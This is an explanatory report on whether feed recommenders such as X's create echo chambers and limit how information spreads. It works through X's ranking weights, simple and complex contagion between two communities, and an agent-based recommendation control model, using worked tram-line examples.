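# Recommendation-driven echo chambers and the spread of information in polarised social networks

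## What echo chambers, feed recommenders and information cascades are

An echo chamber is a group whose members hold similar opinions and receive content mostly from one another. Social media platforms use software to pick the posts each user sees. A common worry is that this software creates echo chambers by showing people posts from those who already agree with them, which splits the population into opposed camps and stops news and arguments from travelling between them. Studies have examined parts of this claim with mathematical theory, computer simulation, records of real posts and experiments on live platforms. Their results conflict in places, partly because researchers measured different things under similar names.

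### Networks and the groups inside them

In this report, a social network consists of users and the directed follow links between them. If Ben follows Ana, her posts can reach him, but his posts can reach her only if she follows him back. A community is a set of users with many links among themselves and few to everyone else. Communities form around towns, languages and football clubs as well as politics, so their members need not share opinions.

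Communities in a social network often form along lines of opinion because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to link to one another. People follow those who resemble them and unfollow those who annoy them. People who are already connected also influence each other and grow more alike, which produces much the same pattern. Either process can create such communities without recommendation software.

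The communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella popularised the term "echo chamber" when writing about conservative radio, television and newspaper comment in the United States. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2025) gives their meaning as "a bounded media space that amplifies messages while insulating them from rebuttal". "Filter bubble" comes from the activist and writer Eli Pariser, whose 2011 book of that name described how software uses a person's past behaviour to make a private selection of information for them.

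People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and distinguished a filter bubble, which affects an individual whose content comes to match their own preferences, from an echo chamber, which is a property of a group. Someone whose feed shows only posts against a new tram line is in a filter bubble even if the people who wrote those posts have never heard of one another. Forty campaigners who follow only each other form an echo chamber even on a platform that shows every post in chronological order.

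"Polarisation" is defined even less consistently, with at least twelve definitions in the literature by the count that Pappalardo and colleagues cite. The definition used here concerns only opinions. If each person's opinion is placed on a line from −1 to 1, a population is polarised when the opinions gather around two opposed values. This does not depend on who is linked to whom. People in a polarised population may still follow others across the divide, and a network may split into tight communities, by language for instance, that each contain the full range of views.

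### A cascade, step by step

An information cascade is all the shares of one piece of content as it passes from user to user. Its size is the number of users who share it.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Ella want the tram line, and Finn, Gita and Hugo oppose it. Ben and Cleo follow Ana. Dev follows Ben. Ella and Finn follow Cleo, and Gita follows Finn. Ana posts an article about the cost of the line. Ben and Cleo repost it. Dev and Ella see the reposts and scroll past. Finn reposts the article from Cleo, and Gita reposts it from Finn. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Finn and Gita have shared the article, so the cascade has size five. The size does not include Dev and Ella, who saw the article but did not share it.

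The cascade began among supporters of the line, and two of its five sharers are opponents. Those two are its cross-group spread, the part of a cascade outside the opinion group where it began. Simulations produce thousands of cascades at a time, and modellers often report only the maximum cascade size, the size of the largest cascade in a run.

### How a feed recommender works

In the tram example, content moved only along follow links. But on most large platforms, a system called a feed recommender chooses and orders the posts a user sees. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published code for its default feed, "For You", several times since March 2023.

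Twitter's description of its 2023 recommendation system says that users posted roughly 500 million times a day. Each time a user opened the feed, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, some of them from accounts the user followed. To rank the posts from followed accounts, it relied most on a model of how likely the user was to interact with the author, so posts from an account the user always ignored would tend to drop out.

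The other candidates came from accounts the user did not follow, and the software found them in two ways. It looked at what accounts the user followed, and people with similar interests, had reacted to. It also described users and posts as lists of numbers and looked for close matches, which by then was the larger source. A component called SimClusters sorted users into 145,000 overlapping communities, from friend groups of a few thousand people to news and pop-culture audiences of hundreds of millions. The more users from a community liked a post, the more strongly the system associated the post with that community.

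On average, half of the posts in the finished feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the ranking system for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, describe the 1,500 candidate posts as also split about evenly between accounts the user followed and accounts they did not.

A neural network then predicted how the user would react to each candidate, and the system added up the predictions:

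S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction, and S is the post's score. Li and Gao list weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The formula has no term for agreement. Suppose a user would probably argue with one post, with a 10% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 2% of a like, and would approve of another, with chances of 1%, 10% and 40%. The first post scores 1.37, about three times the second post's score of about 0.44.

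X has changed much of this in 2026. On 20 January it released code for a new system, which showed how the whole For You feed works, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the description X published with its May update (X, 2026), a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on its Grok model has replaced every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules. The network works from the user's history of reactions.

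Candidate posts still come from both accounts the user follows and accounts they do not. To find posts from unfollowed accounts, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts across the platform that best match the user's history. The ranker predicts fifteen reactions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. A further step adjusts the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts. X's description does not give the number of candidates or the share from each source, so the figures of 1,500 and one-half are best read as applying to 2023.

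X published the weights in August with the rest of its ranking parameters and filters, and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Li and Gao note that the score is still a weighted sum, but the weight on replies had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the quarrelsome post in the invented example would now score 0.52 and the agreeable one 0.35, a much smaller lead than before.

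These numbers can change within months. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, reports that the penalty on a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December. At the December weight, a 1% chance that the user will dismiss a post lowers its score by 0.56 points, enough to cancel the quarrelsome post's whole score. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes weights from different months. Still, it seems to matter a lot whether people respond to an opposing view by replying or by tapping "not interested".

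Another change favours existing ties. In July, X began to boost the posts of "mutuals", people who follow each other, according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the change would also "help clusters form around interests more easily" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain.

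A recommender of this kind can close a path by ranking posts from an opponent the user follows too low to appear, and can open one by retrieving a post from an account to which the user has no link. In the tram example, Hugo follows nobody who favours the line, so in a feed of followed accounts Ana's article could reach him only if he followed Finn or Gita. A recommender could show it to him directly, but it is harder to say whether it would. Retrieval by similarity tends to bring people what others with similar histories liked, and for Hugo that may well mean more posts against the tram. But people with similar histories can hold different opinions, and two people who disagree about trams may both like local news.

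### What a simulation can establish

Researchers outside X cannot switch its recommender on and off for a whole population to see how cascades change, but they can use an agent-based simulation as a substitute. This is a computer program with a population of simulated users, called agents, each with an opinion and a list of accounts to follow. Simple rules, usually partly random, determine when an agent posts, who receives the post and how a recipient's opinion moves. The researcher runs the rules for many thousands of steps, records the outcome, changes one number and runs them again. Oliveira and colleagues' recommendation control model, for example, represents the recommender as a single adjustable filter on who receives a post.

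Simulation supports conditional claims, such as that under a given set of rules, increasing one factor reduces another. It can show that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce an effect, or that an effect that seemed obvious does not appear. Pappalardo and colleagues say that simulations are reproducible and let researchers vary one factor at a time, but warn that they rest on heavy assumptions and may not reflect real dynamics. Modellers can narrow this gap by calibration, which means tuning the program until its output resembles recorded data. Calibration is of limited help because quite different rules can produce the same distribution of cascade sizes. Estimating the size of an effect on a real platform requires evidence from that platform.

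### The claim, taken apart

The worry about recommenders and echo chambers runs together three statements:

1. The feed recommender favours posts from people whose opinions are close to the user's own.
2. This preference divides the network into communities with opposed opinions.
3. The division limits the spread of information.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A recommender might favour like-minded accounts and leave opinions and follow links roughly unchanged. Homophily might divide a network without a recommender. A divided network might still carry very large cascades if each community is big and its members repost readily. An audit that finds like-minded posts in people's feeds has therefore tested only the first statement, and a simulation that begins with two separate communities cannot show that recommendation caused the division.

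"Limits" can also mean either that cascades become smaller or that fewer of them cross from one opinion group to the other. In the tram article example, changing only who reposts can affect one outcome without the other, even though the eight people and their follow links stay the same.

| What happens | Who shares the article | Size | Sharers in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and Gita repost; Dev and Ella scroll past | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Finn, Gita | 5 | 2 |
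| Dev and Ella repost; Finn scrolls past | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev, Ella | 5 | 0 |
| Only Cleo and Finn repost | Ana, Cleo, Finn | 3 | 1 |

When Finn scrolls past, no opponent of the tram shares the article, yet the cascade is as large as before. When only Cleo and Finn repost it, the cascade shrinks to three. A researcher who recorded only size would rate the first two cases as equal and the last as the worst for the spread of information, even though an opponent shared the article in that case.

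## How information spreads between two communities in theory

In the tram example, the size of the cascade and its spread across groups varied independently, depending on who happened to repost. We can use theory to estimate how much the two differ on average, which depends largely on what happens when a person sees the same item more than once.

In simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance of making someone share. If that chance is β, n exposures lead to a share with probability 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Tang, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. With β at 10%, one exposure gives a 10% chance of sharing, two give 19% and three give 27%. In complex contagion, exposures reinforce one another. The extreme version is a threshold, where a person shares if and only if enough of their contacts have. News of a road closure may well spread by simple contagion,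 whereas joining a risky protest probably takes more than one friend's example.

### Simple contagion in small cascades

In *Modeling information spread across networks with communities using a multitype branching process*, Dubovskaya, Pena and O'Sullivan (2024) describe simple contagion between two communities as a branching process, in which each sharer produces a random number of new sharers. Someone who shares gets one chance to pass the item to each contact and then stops. They focus on cascades in which each share causes fewer than one further share on average, so every cascade eventually dies out. They chose this case because even the largest cascades on Twitter reach only a small fraction of users.

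The average outcome takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that two groups of equal size behave alike, and that each share causes on average R_in further shares inside the sharer's own group and R_out in the other. Let H be the expected number of shares in the home group, counting the original post, and O the expected number outside it. Then

H = 1 + R_in·H + R_out·O

O = R_in·O + R_out·H

In the equation for H, the 1 is the original post. Each home share that it causes starts a cascade of its own, with H home shares on average. Each outside share also starts a cascade, and because the groups are mirror images, that cascade sends O shares back into the home group. Adding the two equations gives H + O = 1/(1 − R_in − R_out). Subtracting them gives H − O = 1/(1 − R_in + R_out). So

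H = ½[1/(1 − R_in − R_out) + 1/(1 − R_in + R_out)]

O = ½[1/(1 − R_in − R_out) − 1/(1 − R_in + R_out)]

These hold as long as R_in + R_out is below 1. *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (2021) derives expected cascade sizes from the same kind of averages.

In a hypothetical example, every user has eight followers, and each follower who receives a post has a 0.1 probability of sharing it, so each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average. The mixing fraction m, the proportion of links that join different communities, determines how those 0.8 shares divide between the two communities.

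| Case | R_in | R_out | Home shares | Outside shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of links cross | 0.792 | 0.008 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Half of links cross | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Half of links cross, but no post gets through on them | 0.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

Separating the groups cuts outside shares by a factor of ten but leaves the average total at exactly five. Each sharer still has eight followers who are as likely to share as before, so the distribution of cascade sizes doesn't change either.

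In the last row of the table, links still cross between the communities, but the posts on them are blocked and no one else receives them instead. Each share now causes only 0.4 further shares, and the cascade shrinks by two-thirds. A recommender could replace a follower from the other community with a like-minded one in a post's audience, which would change who sees the post, or it could withhold the post without replacing the follower, which would also make the cascade smaller. The size of this reduction depends on how mixed the network was to begin with. If only 1% of links crossed, blocking all of them would lower the total from 5.0 to 4.8.

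Averages also hide how few cascades cross between the communities. In this model, when 1% of links connect the two communities, only about one cascade in 28 is shared by anyone on the other side, but those that cross get about five shares there on average. With even mixing, 45% of cascades cross.

### When one group is keener than the other

The constant total depends on both groups being equally willing to share, which they usually would not be for political content. Brooks and Porter (2024) model this difference in willingness in *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process*. In their model, each piece of content expresses a fixed opinion, and people share it only if their own opinion lies within a set distance of it. The content's opinion reproduction number is the average number of contacts who pass it on, and large cascades become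 possible when this number exceeds 1.

The reproduction number can differ between two posts in the same network. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people share posts that lie within 0.1 of their own view, and each sharer has eight further contacts. A moderate post at 0.5 appeals to 20% of people and has a reproduction number of 1.6, while an extreme post at 0 appeals to 10% and has a reproduction number of 0.8. In a polarised population, the moderate post could easily fail to spread instead, because few people would hold opinions near 0.5. Brooks and Porter assign opinions without regard to who is linked to whom, so their network has no echo chambers.

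Separation into echo chambers can enlarge cascades when one group is keener to share an item than the other. In the earlier example with eight followers, suppose members of the home group share with a chance of 0.12 and members of the other group with a chance of 0.08, so the average is still 0.1. With even mixing, a cascade that starts in the home group again has five shares on average, 3.4 of them in that group. With only 1% of links crossing between groups, it averages 20.6 shares, all but 0.4 of them in the home group, because the item mostly stays among people who like it and each share there causes nearly one more. The same separation shrinks a cascade that starts in the less keen group from an average of 5.0 shares to 3.3.

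Jackson and López-Pintado (2011), in *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents and Homophily*, prove a related result for behaviour that people can drop and take up again. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of others that one adopter would win over in each group if the group kept entirely to itself. If both numbers are above 1, the behaviour takes hold at any level of mixing. If both are below 1, it never does. The interesting case has one on each side of 1. When the product x₁x₂ is also below 1, the behaviour takes hold only if the fraction of meetings that people have within their own group exceeds

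π₀ = (1 − x₁x₂) / (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂)

For x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.3, this comes to 0.61. In a well-mixed population, too many of the keen group's meetings are with people who will not adopt the behaviour. When homophily is above 0.61, the keen group can sustain the behaviour, and some of it then spreads to the other group. So homophily can help a behaviour spread even when each exposure acts independently.

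A difference in the number of contacts can create a similar imbalance. Dubovskaya and colleagues simulated two communities of 5,000 people, one with about three contacts each and the other with about seven, and joined them by 100 links. Cascades that started in the sparse community were usually smaller, but when the chance of passing an item on was 0.12, some grew nearly as large as those from the dense community. When the researchers removed the 100 links, cascades from the sparse community no longer grew that large, while those from the dense community changed little.

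### When a cascade fills its community

The branching calculation assumes that sharers never run out of new people to reach. This is reasonable for a cascade of five but not for one that reaches much of a community. Suppose two communities have 500 members each, every user again has eight followers, and the chance of sharing is now 0.2. At first, each share causes 1.6 more on average, so a post may spread widely.

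It does so about 70% of the time, because the first few followers sometimes all ignore it. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2023) gives a formula for how far it then spreads. For a single community where very few people share it at first, the formula reduces to s = 1 − e^(−1.6s), where s is the fraction who end up sharing. The solution is s = 0.64, or about 320 people.

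Those 320 sharers have 2,560 links to followers. If 1% of links cross between the communities, about 26 of these lead into the other one. With a 0.2 chance of a share through each link, they produce about five shares there. Each of those shares has a 70% chance of starting a large cascade. The probability that at least one does is 1 − e^(−5.12 × 0.70), or roughly 97%, so the information would rarely stay within one community even though the network looks almost completely divided.

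Separation has to be much stronger before it works as a barrier. With one link in a thousand crossing, the probability falls to about 30%. If the communities had 5,000 members each, it would be back at 97%, because ten times as many sharers would have ten times as many links across. The probability here depends on the number of links that can carry the information across, and in a large community even a small percentage of links can be enough. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* cites research on animal networks with a compatible finding that divisions between subgroups held back infection, but had a marked effect only when they were very strong.

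These estimates are generous in one respect, since they assume that members of the other community have the same 0.2 chance of sharing. If their chance is only 0.1, the 26 links produce two or three shares there, each of which grows to about five in total before the spread dies out. The cascade then ends with about 320 sharers in the home community and about a dozen outside it. Adding more bridges would raise the dozen, but the cascade would still fail to sustain itself among people reluctant to share it. It would be hard to tell this reluctance from a lack of links using only the final counts.

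Bridges can also carry a cascade to more communities without spreading it further within each one. *Epidemic spreading on modular networks* (Valdez, Braunstein and Havlin, 2019) models a disease and varies the number of people who connect communities. Near the point where large outbreaks first become possible, with more of these connectors the disease reached most communities but infected only a small part of each.

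None of this gives reason to expect that an intermediate degree of separation is ideal when the groups are equally keen. Aiyappa and colleagues solved the equations of simple contagion for two communities and found no such ideal, though complex contagion behaves differently. Their equations track fractions of people and leave out chance, so they don't account for the 70% of cascades that fail to cross between communities when one link in a thousand does.

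### Complex contagion and the best degree of separation

*Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) uses the linear threshold model. In this model, a user becomes active (shares the item or adopts the behaviour) once more than a fixed fraction of their contacts are active, and then stays active. The paper sets this threshold at 0.4, so a user with 20 contacts needs at least nine of them to be active.

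Their network had 131,056 users with an average of 20 links each, split into two communities of equal size. They varied m and the fraction of users who were active at the start (the seeds), all of whom were in one community. When seeds made up 10% of the whole network, the item barely spread at any m. At 13%, it could spread throughout the seeds' community, but only if few links connected the two communities. At 17%, it could spread throughout both, but only for a middle range of m. Reaching everyone took the fewest seeds when m was about 0.22.

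Both extremes fail, for opposite reasons. A rough calculation with their settings shows the trade-off. The seeds make up 17% of the network, or 34% of the home community. For users with exactly 20 contacts, the table gives the fraction who would cross the threshold immediately, first in the home community when only the seeds are active, and then in the other community, assuming everyone in the home community has become active.

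| Mixing fraction m | Home users whom the seeds activate at once | Outside users whom a fully active home community activates at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.22 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.3% | 75% |

At m = 0.10, the item spreads easily through the home community but not beyond it, because an outside user needs nine active contacts and has on average only two contacts there. At m = 0.50, the home community never becomes fully active. Half of everyone's contacts are in the community without seeds, so hardly any home user sees nine active contacts. If the home community did become fully active, it would convert most outsiders immediately. At m = 0.22, enough home users cross the threshold to start a chain reaction, and once the home community is fully active, about 2% of outsiders follow. That 2% can be enough to spread the item through the outside community, because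 outsiders still have most of their links to one another and each new convert brings others closer to their thresholds.

With enough seeds, there is no upper limit on mixing. The item spreads through its starting community however many links lead to the other one, and it reaches the other community as long as there are enough bridges. Nematzadeh and colleagues still found the middle range of mixing when they changed the size of the network, the number of links and the number of communities, and when they varied the threshold up to about 0.5. Above that threshold, an item that started in a tight community did not spread beyond it.

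*Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs* (2026) also reports an intermediate optimum, in a model where people influence one another in groups of three as well as in pairs. When only pairs have influence, the item spreads less as more of the pairs lie inside such groups. When the groups also have influence, a moderate overlap between pairs and groups is best for spread. The model has no opposed communities, but here too an optimum appears only when exposures reinforce one another.

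### The fastest mixture

A cascade that reaches everyone may still be too slow to matter. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2020) measured speed as the fraction of users who became active after the start, divided by the number of time steps until nothing changed. It used the same kind of two-community network, with 100,000 users, an average of ten links each, a threshold of 0.35 and 10% of users as seeds.

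The item spread fastest at m = 0.17. At 0.13 it still reached nearly everyone, but it hardly spread in the other community until it had finished spreading in the home community. At 0.21 it finished spreading in both communities at almost the same time, but took longer in each than at 0.17 because the home community had lost too many of its internal links. The difference between 0.17 and the earlier figure of 0.22 is weak evidence about speed versus reach, because the two studies used different thresholds and numbers of links.

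The best value of m also depends on how many users start with the information and how many it must reach. To reach only 15% of users from the same 10% start, complete separation was fastest, because the home community alone held enough people. When 20% of users were seeds, mixing the communities evenly reached everyone fastest. Peng and colleagues also found an optimum when they rewired the links of a Twitter network of 81,306 users, but its position depended on the network. Platforms therefore have no universal best value of m to aim for.

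### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The threshold results assume that many people are active from the start. With seeds at 17% of the network in the 2014 study, about 22,000 people are active before anyone else reacts. An ordinary cascade starts with one post, which would almost never spread with a threshold of 0.4 and around 20 contacts per user. The results therefore seem a better guide to the spread of a habit or campaign that many people take up independently than to that of a single article passed from user to user.

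The placement of the seeds also matters. Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, scattered seeds at random over 160 communities and still found that the final reach was greatest at an intermediate m. Some communities received more seeds than others by chance, became active first and then activated their neighbours. When every community had the same number of seeds, the final reach no longer depended on m.

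Another assumption is that nobody ever acts below the threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, relaxed this assumption in a ring-shaped network, where people have ties to their nearest neighbours and normally need two active contacts to adopt. Under a strict threshold, replacing too many of these short ties with random long ones can stop the spread, because a lone long tie supplies only one exposure. In simulations with 1,000 people, however, the network with long ties was faster when people had a chance above 0.74% of adopting after a single exposure.

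That is a very small chance, and Eckles and colleagues point out that empirical studies of social contagion find substantial adoption by people with only one adopting contact. Their ring has no separate communities, and they measured how long the item took to reach everyone, so they did not test the optimum for m directly. Still, the argument that separation helps information spread looks fragile if it depends on people ignoring a single exposure more than 99% of the time.

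Spread also depends on whether people respond to the number of their contacts who are active, meaning those who have shared the item, or to the fraction, as in the linear threshold model. Suppose a recommender adds posts from ten strangers to the feed of someone who follows 20 accounts, and none of the strangers has shared the item. If the person needs a fixed number of active contacts before sharing, the strangers have no effect. If the person needs more than 40% to be active, the requirement rises from nine to 13. In that case, a broader feed could slow the item's spread without removing any path along which it travels.

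The kind of contagion may depend on the content. Aiyappa and colleagues simulated people who hold several connected beliefs and prefer them to fit together. A new belief that resolved a conflict among the old ones spread like a simple contagion. When a new belief challenged a set that already fitted together, people resisted it until they had encountered it repeatedly, and it again spread furthest when the communities were moderately separated. In this model, an article could spread by simple contagion on its own side but much more like a threshold contagion on the other. The few links that are enough to carry a shared joke between communities might therefore be far too few to carry an argument.

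Recorded data will not easily show whether information spreads through reinforcement. Tang and colleagues simulated two communities in which only about 5% of links crossed between them. Each exposure acted independently but was four times as likely to succeed in one community as in the other. When they fitted a single curve to the whole population, it had the S shape that researchers often take as a sign of reinforcement. This happened because people with many active contacts were mostly in the more receptive community, so the number of exposures tended to indicate which community someone belonged to. A model that allowed for two kinds of people recovered the correct rules. Tang and colleagues have so far shown this only with simulated contagions, but in a polarised network it would be easy to mistake a difference between communities for reinforcement.

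In the recommendation control model of Oliveira and colleagues, a user's chance of posting an item depends on the gap between the item's opinion and the user's own, and several contacts do not have to post it first. The model is therefore closer to simple contagion. If separation enlarges a cascade in this model, a difference in willingness to share is more likely to be the cause than reinforcement.

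## How the recommendation control model works

Oliveira and colleagues extended the polarisation model from *Modelling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021). In the 2021 model, users could not repost, so no cascade could grow beyond one user. The extension gives each user a limited memory of received posts and lets them repost from it. As posts spread, they change the opinions of the users they reach, which affects where later posts can go.

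Every user has an opinion b between −1 and 1, and every item of content has an opinion θ on the same scale. When a user creates an item, the program draws θ at random, with all values equally likely, and θ never changes. Someone strongly opposed to a tram line is therefore as likely to create content supporting it as content opposing it. The user's own opinion matters only when they decide whether to post the item.

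### One post, five steps

A simulation repeats the same five steps many times (a million in the cascade experiments). This example follows one post through those steps. Opinions range from −1, the strongest opposition to the tram, to 1, the strongest support. Cleo is at 0.8, and her followers are Ella, at 0.6, and Finn, at −0.7. Ana's article has an opinion value of 0.5 and is at the top of Cleo's memory list. The invented settings are an innovation probability μ of 0.2, a recommendation control φ of 0 and an opinion step Δ of 0.1.

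1. Activating. The program picks one user at random, with the same chance for everyone. Here it picks Cleo.
2. Posting. With probability μ, Cleo creates a new item. Otherwise, she takes the item at the top of her memory list, which is Ana's article. The posting filter then gives the chance that she posts it, based on the gap between the article's opinion and her own. The gap is 0.3 and the chance is cos²(π/2 × 0.3), or 79%. Suppose she posts it.
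3. Receiving. The receiving filter gives each follower a separate chance of getting the post, based on the gap between the follower's opinion and Cleo's. Ella's gap is 0.2 and her chance is 90%. Finn's gap is 1.5 and his chance is 50%. Suppose both get the article, which goes to the top of their memory lists.
4. Realigning. Each recipient's opinion moves by Δ. The chance of moving away from the post is half the gap between the post's opinion and the recipient's; otherwise, the recipient moves towards it. Ella is 0.1 from the article, so she has a 95% chance of moving towards it, from 0.6 to 0.5. Finn is 1.2 away, so there is a 60% chance that the article repels him, from −0.7 to −0.8. Suppose both of these happen.
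5. Rewiring. A follower who strongly disagrees with the poster may unfollow them and follow a random user instead. Ella is too close to Cleo for this. Finn is now 1.6 away from her, which gives him a 65% chance of leaving.

If Finn leaves, Cleo loses her only follower among the opponents, but Finn still has the article and can repost it the next time the program picks him.

The realigning rule makes strong assumptions about people. A reader whose opinion is a distance g from a post's moves towards it by Δ(1 − g) on average, where Δ is the step size, so posts less than 1 away tend to attract and posts more than 1 away tend to repel. The rule keeps opinions between −1 and 1, so a post can't push someone beyond either extreme. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues justify repulsion by citing research in which social media users became more extreme after seeing opposing views. They set Δ to 0.1 because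 larger steps blurred the distribution of opinions and smaller ones made the simulation slow to settle.

Under the 2021 model's rewiring rule, only a follower whom the post has just repelled can leave. The chance of leaving is zero when the two users' opinions are up to 1 apart and cos²(π/2 × gap) beyond that, which gives 50% at a gap of 1.5 and 100% at a gap of 2. Oliveira and colleagues describe the rule more loosely, as a chance that grows with the difference in opinion.

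The choice of the new account does not depend on opinion. If half the population supports the tram, Finn has about an even chance of replacing Cleo with another supporter. Rewiring can therefore sort the network only through whom people drop. Everyone continues to follow the same number of accounts, though an account can gain or lose followers.

### The two posting filters

The example used conflicting posting, in which a user with opinion b posts an item with opinion θ with probability

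P = cos²(π/2 · |θ − b|)

This probability is 1 when the item matches the user's opinion exactly, falls to 0 at a gap of 1 and returns to 1 at a gap of 2. The alternative, aligned posting, uses the same formula up to a gap of 1 and sets the probability to 0 for larger gaps.

Finn, now at −0.8, is 1.3 away from Ana's article. Under conflicting posting, he has a 21% chance of posting it if it comes up. Under aligned posting, he has no chance of posting it, so he doesn't pass it on. The posting filter can therefore prevent cross-group spread even after the recommender has delivered an item to the other group.

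Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues interpret posts from the far end of the conflicting filter as reactions against the content, such as sharing an article to attack it. But the realigning step doesn't include the poster's view of the article. Suppose Hugo, at −1, shares an article praising the tram and adds a sarcastic comment. His followers respond to the article's opinion, as they would if a supporter had shared it. The model therefore captures the extra circulation an angry repost gives an article, but not the criticism that comes with it.

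The two filters are the same for a user at 0, because no item can be more than 1 away. They differ most for users at the extremes. Averaged over all possible new items, users post half of what they create under conflicting posting, whatever their opinion. Under aligned posting, a user at 0 also posts half, but a user at −1 or 1 posts only a quarter. Switching filters in a population of extremists therefore changes the number of new posts as well as their slant.

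### Memory and innovation

The memory list represents a user's feed and holds up to α items. A new item goes on top, and if the list is full, the bottom item drops out. When the user reposts the top item, that item moves to the bottom. The list resembles a feed sorted from newest to oldest.

In the cascade experiments, α is 1, so each arriving item replaces the one the user had before. Reposting an item leaves it in place, so a user may repost it several times before another arrives. Repeats do not add to the size of a cascade, which counts users, but they give followers who missed the item another chance to receive it. In the simple branching process of the previous section, each sharer had only one chance to pass the item on. Using a longer list seems to make little difference to how well the model reproduces recorded cascade sizes, since Oliveira and colleagues got a similar fit to Twitter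 data with all lengths below 30.

The innovation probability μ predates the rest of the model. Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2015) used it in *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading phenomena*, where an active user either creates an item or looks back a random distance in their feed for one to retweet. In *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media* (2018), users choose old items from memory in proportion to their quality. Oliveira and colleagues' model has neither feature, and a user who doesn't create something new always takes the top item.

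μ strongly influences cascades because it affects how many times each item is posted. If the posting filter stopped new and old items equally often, a fraction μ of all posts would be new, and each item would be posted 1/μ times on average, including repeats by the same user. That is ten times at μ = 0.1 and twice at μ = 0.5. Gleeson and colleagues found that their model becomes a critical branching process as μ approaches 0, with each share causing one further share on average. Popularity then follows a power law, with many small cascades and a few very large ones.

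When μ = 1, nobody reposts, and the model reduces to the 2021 version. When μ = 0, nobody creates new items after the start, and the existing ones circulate until a few dominate.

### What the recommendation control does

The receiving filter stands for the recommender. When user i posts, follower j receives the post with probability

P = cos²(π/2 · |bᵢ − bⱼ| + φ)

The recommendation control φ shifts the curve, which changes the opinion gaps at which posts get through. Values from 0 to π cover every possible shift, because the curve is the same at π as at 0.

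| φ | Gap 0 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 1.5 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3π/8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| π/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3π/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At φ = 0, users who agree completely always receive each other's posts, and so do complete opponents. Users whose opinions are about 1 apart, such as a moderate and an extremist, miss each other's posts. At φ = π/2, posts always pass between users who are 1 apart and never between users with identical opinions or between complete opponents. This setting does not obviously represent any commercial recommender, because it hides everything written by the people a user fully agrees with.

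The columns for gaps of 0 and 2 are identical for every value of φ, because going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 2 adds exactly π to the angle in the formula, and cos² repeats every π. No setting can therefore make posts pass more easily between users who agree completely than between users at opposite extremes, although Oliveira and colleagues write that the filter may let information pass between users who agree "or the opposite". The filter comes closest to favouring like-minded users when φ is around 3π/4, where posts pass most easily between users half a point apart.

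The effect of φ also depends on how opinions are distributed. If half the population is at −1 and half at 1, every gap is either 0 or 2, and every post has the same chance of delivery, cos²φ, on every link. Until opinions move, raising φ from 0 to π/2 reduces delivery equally within and between the two camps, from 100% to 15% at 3π/8 and 0% at π/2, so it does nothing to separate them. At exactly π/2, opinions would never change because no posts would be delivered.

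If opinions are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1 and people follow one another at random, the average chance of delivery is

½ − sin(2φ)/(2π)

This is 50% at both φ = 0 and φ = π/2, and always stays between 34% and 66%. The same change in φ can therefore stop communication in a polarised population without changing the amount in a varied one. As opinions shift during a simulation, a fixed φ can also go from blocking most posts to delivering most of them. For these reasons, φ doesn't work as a scale from weak to strong recommendation.

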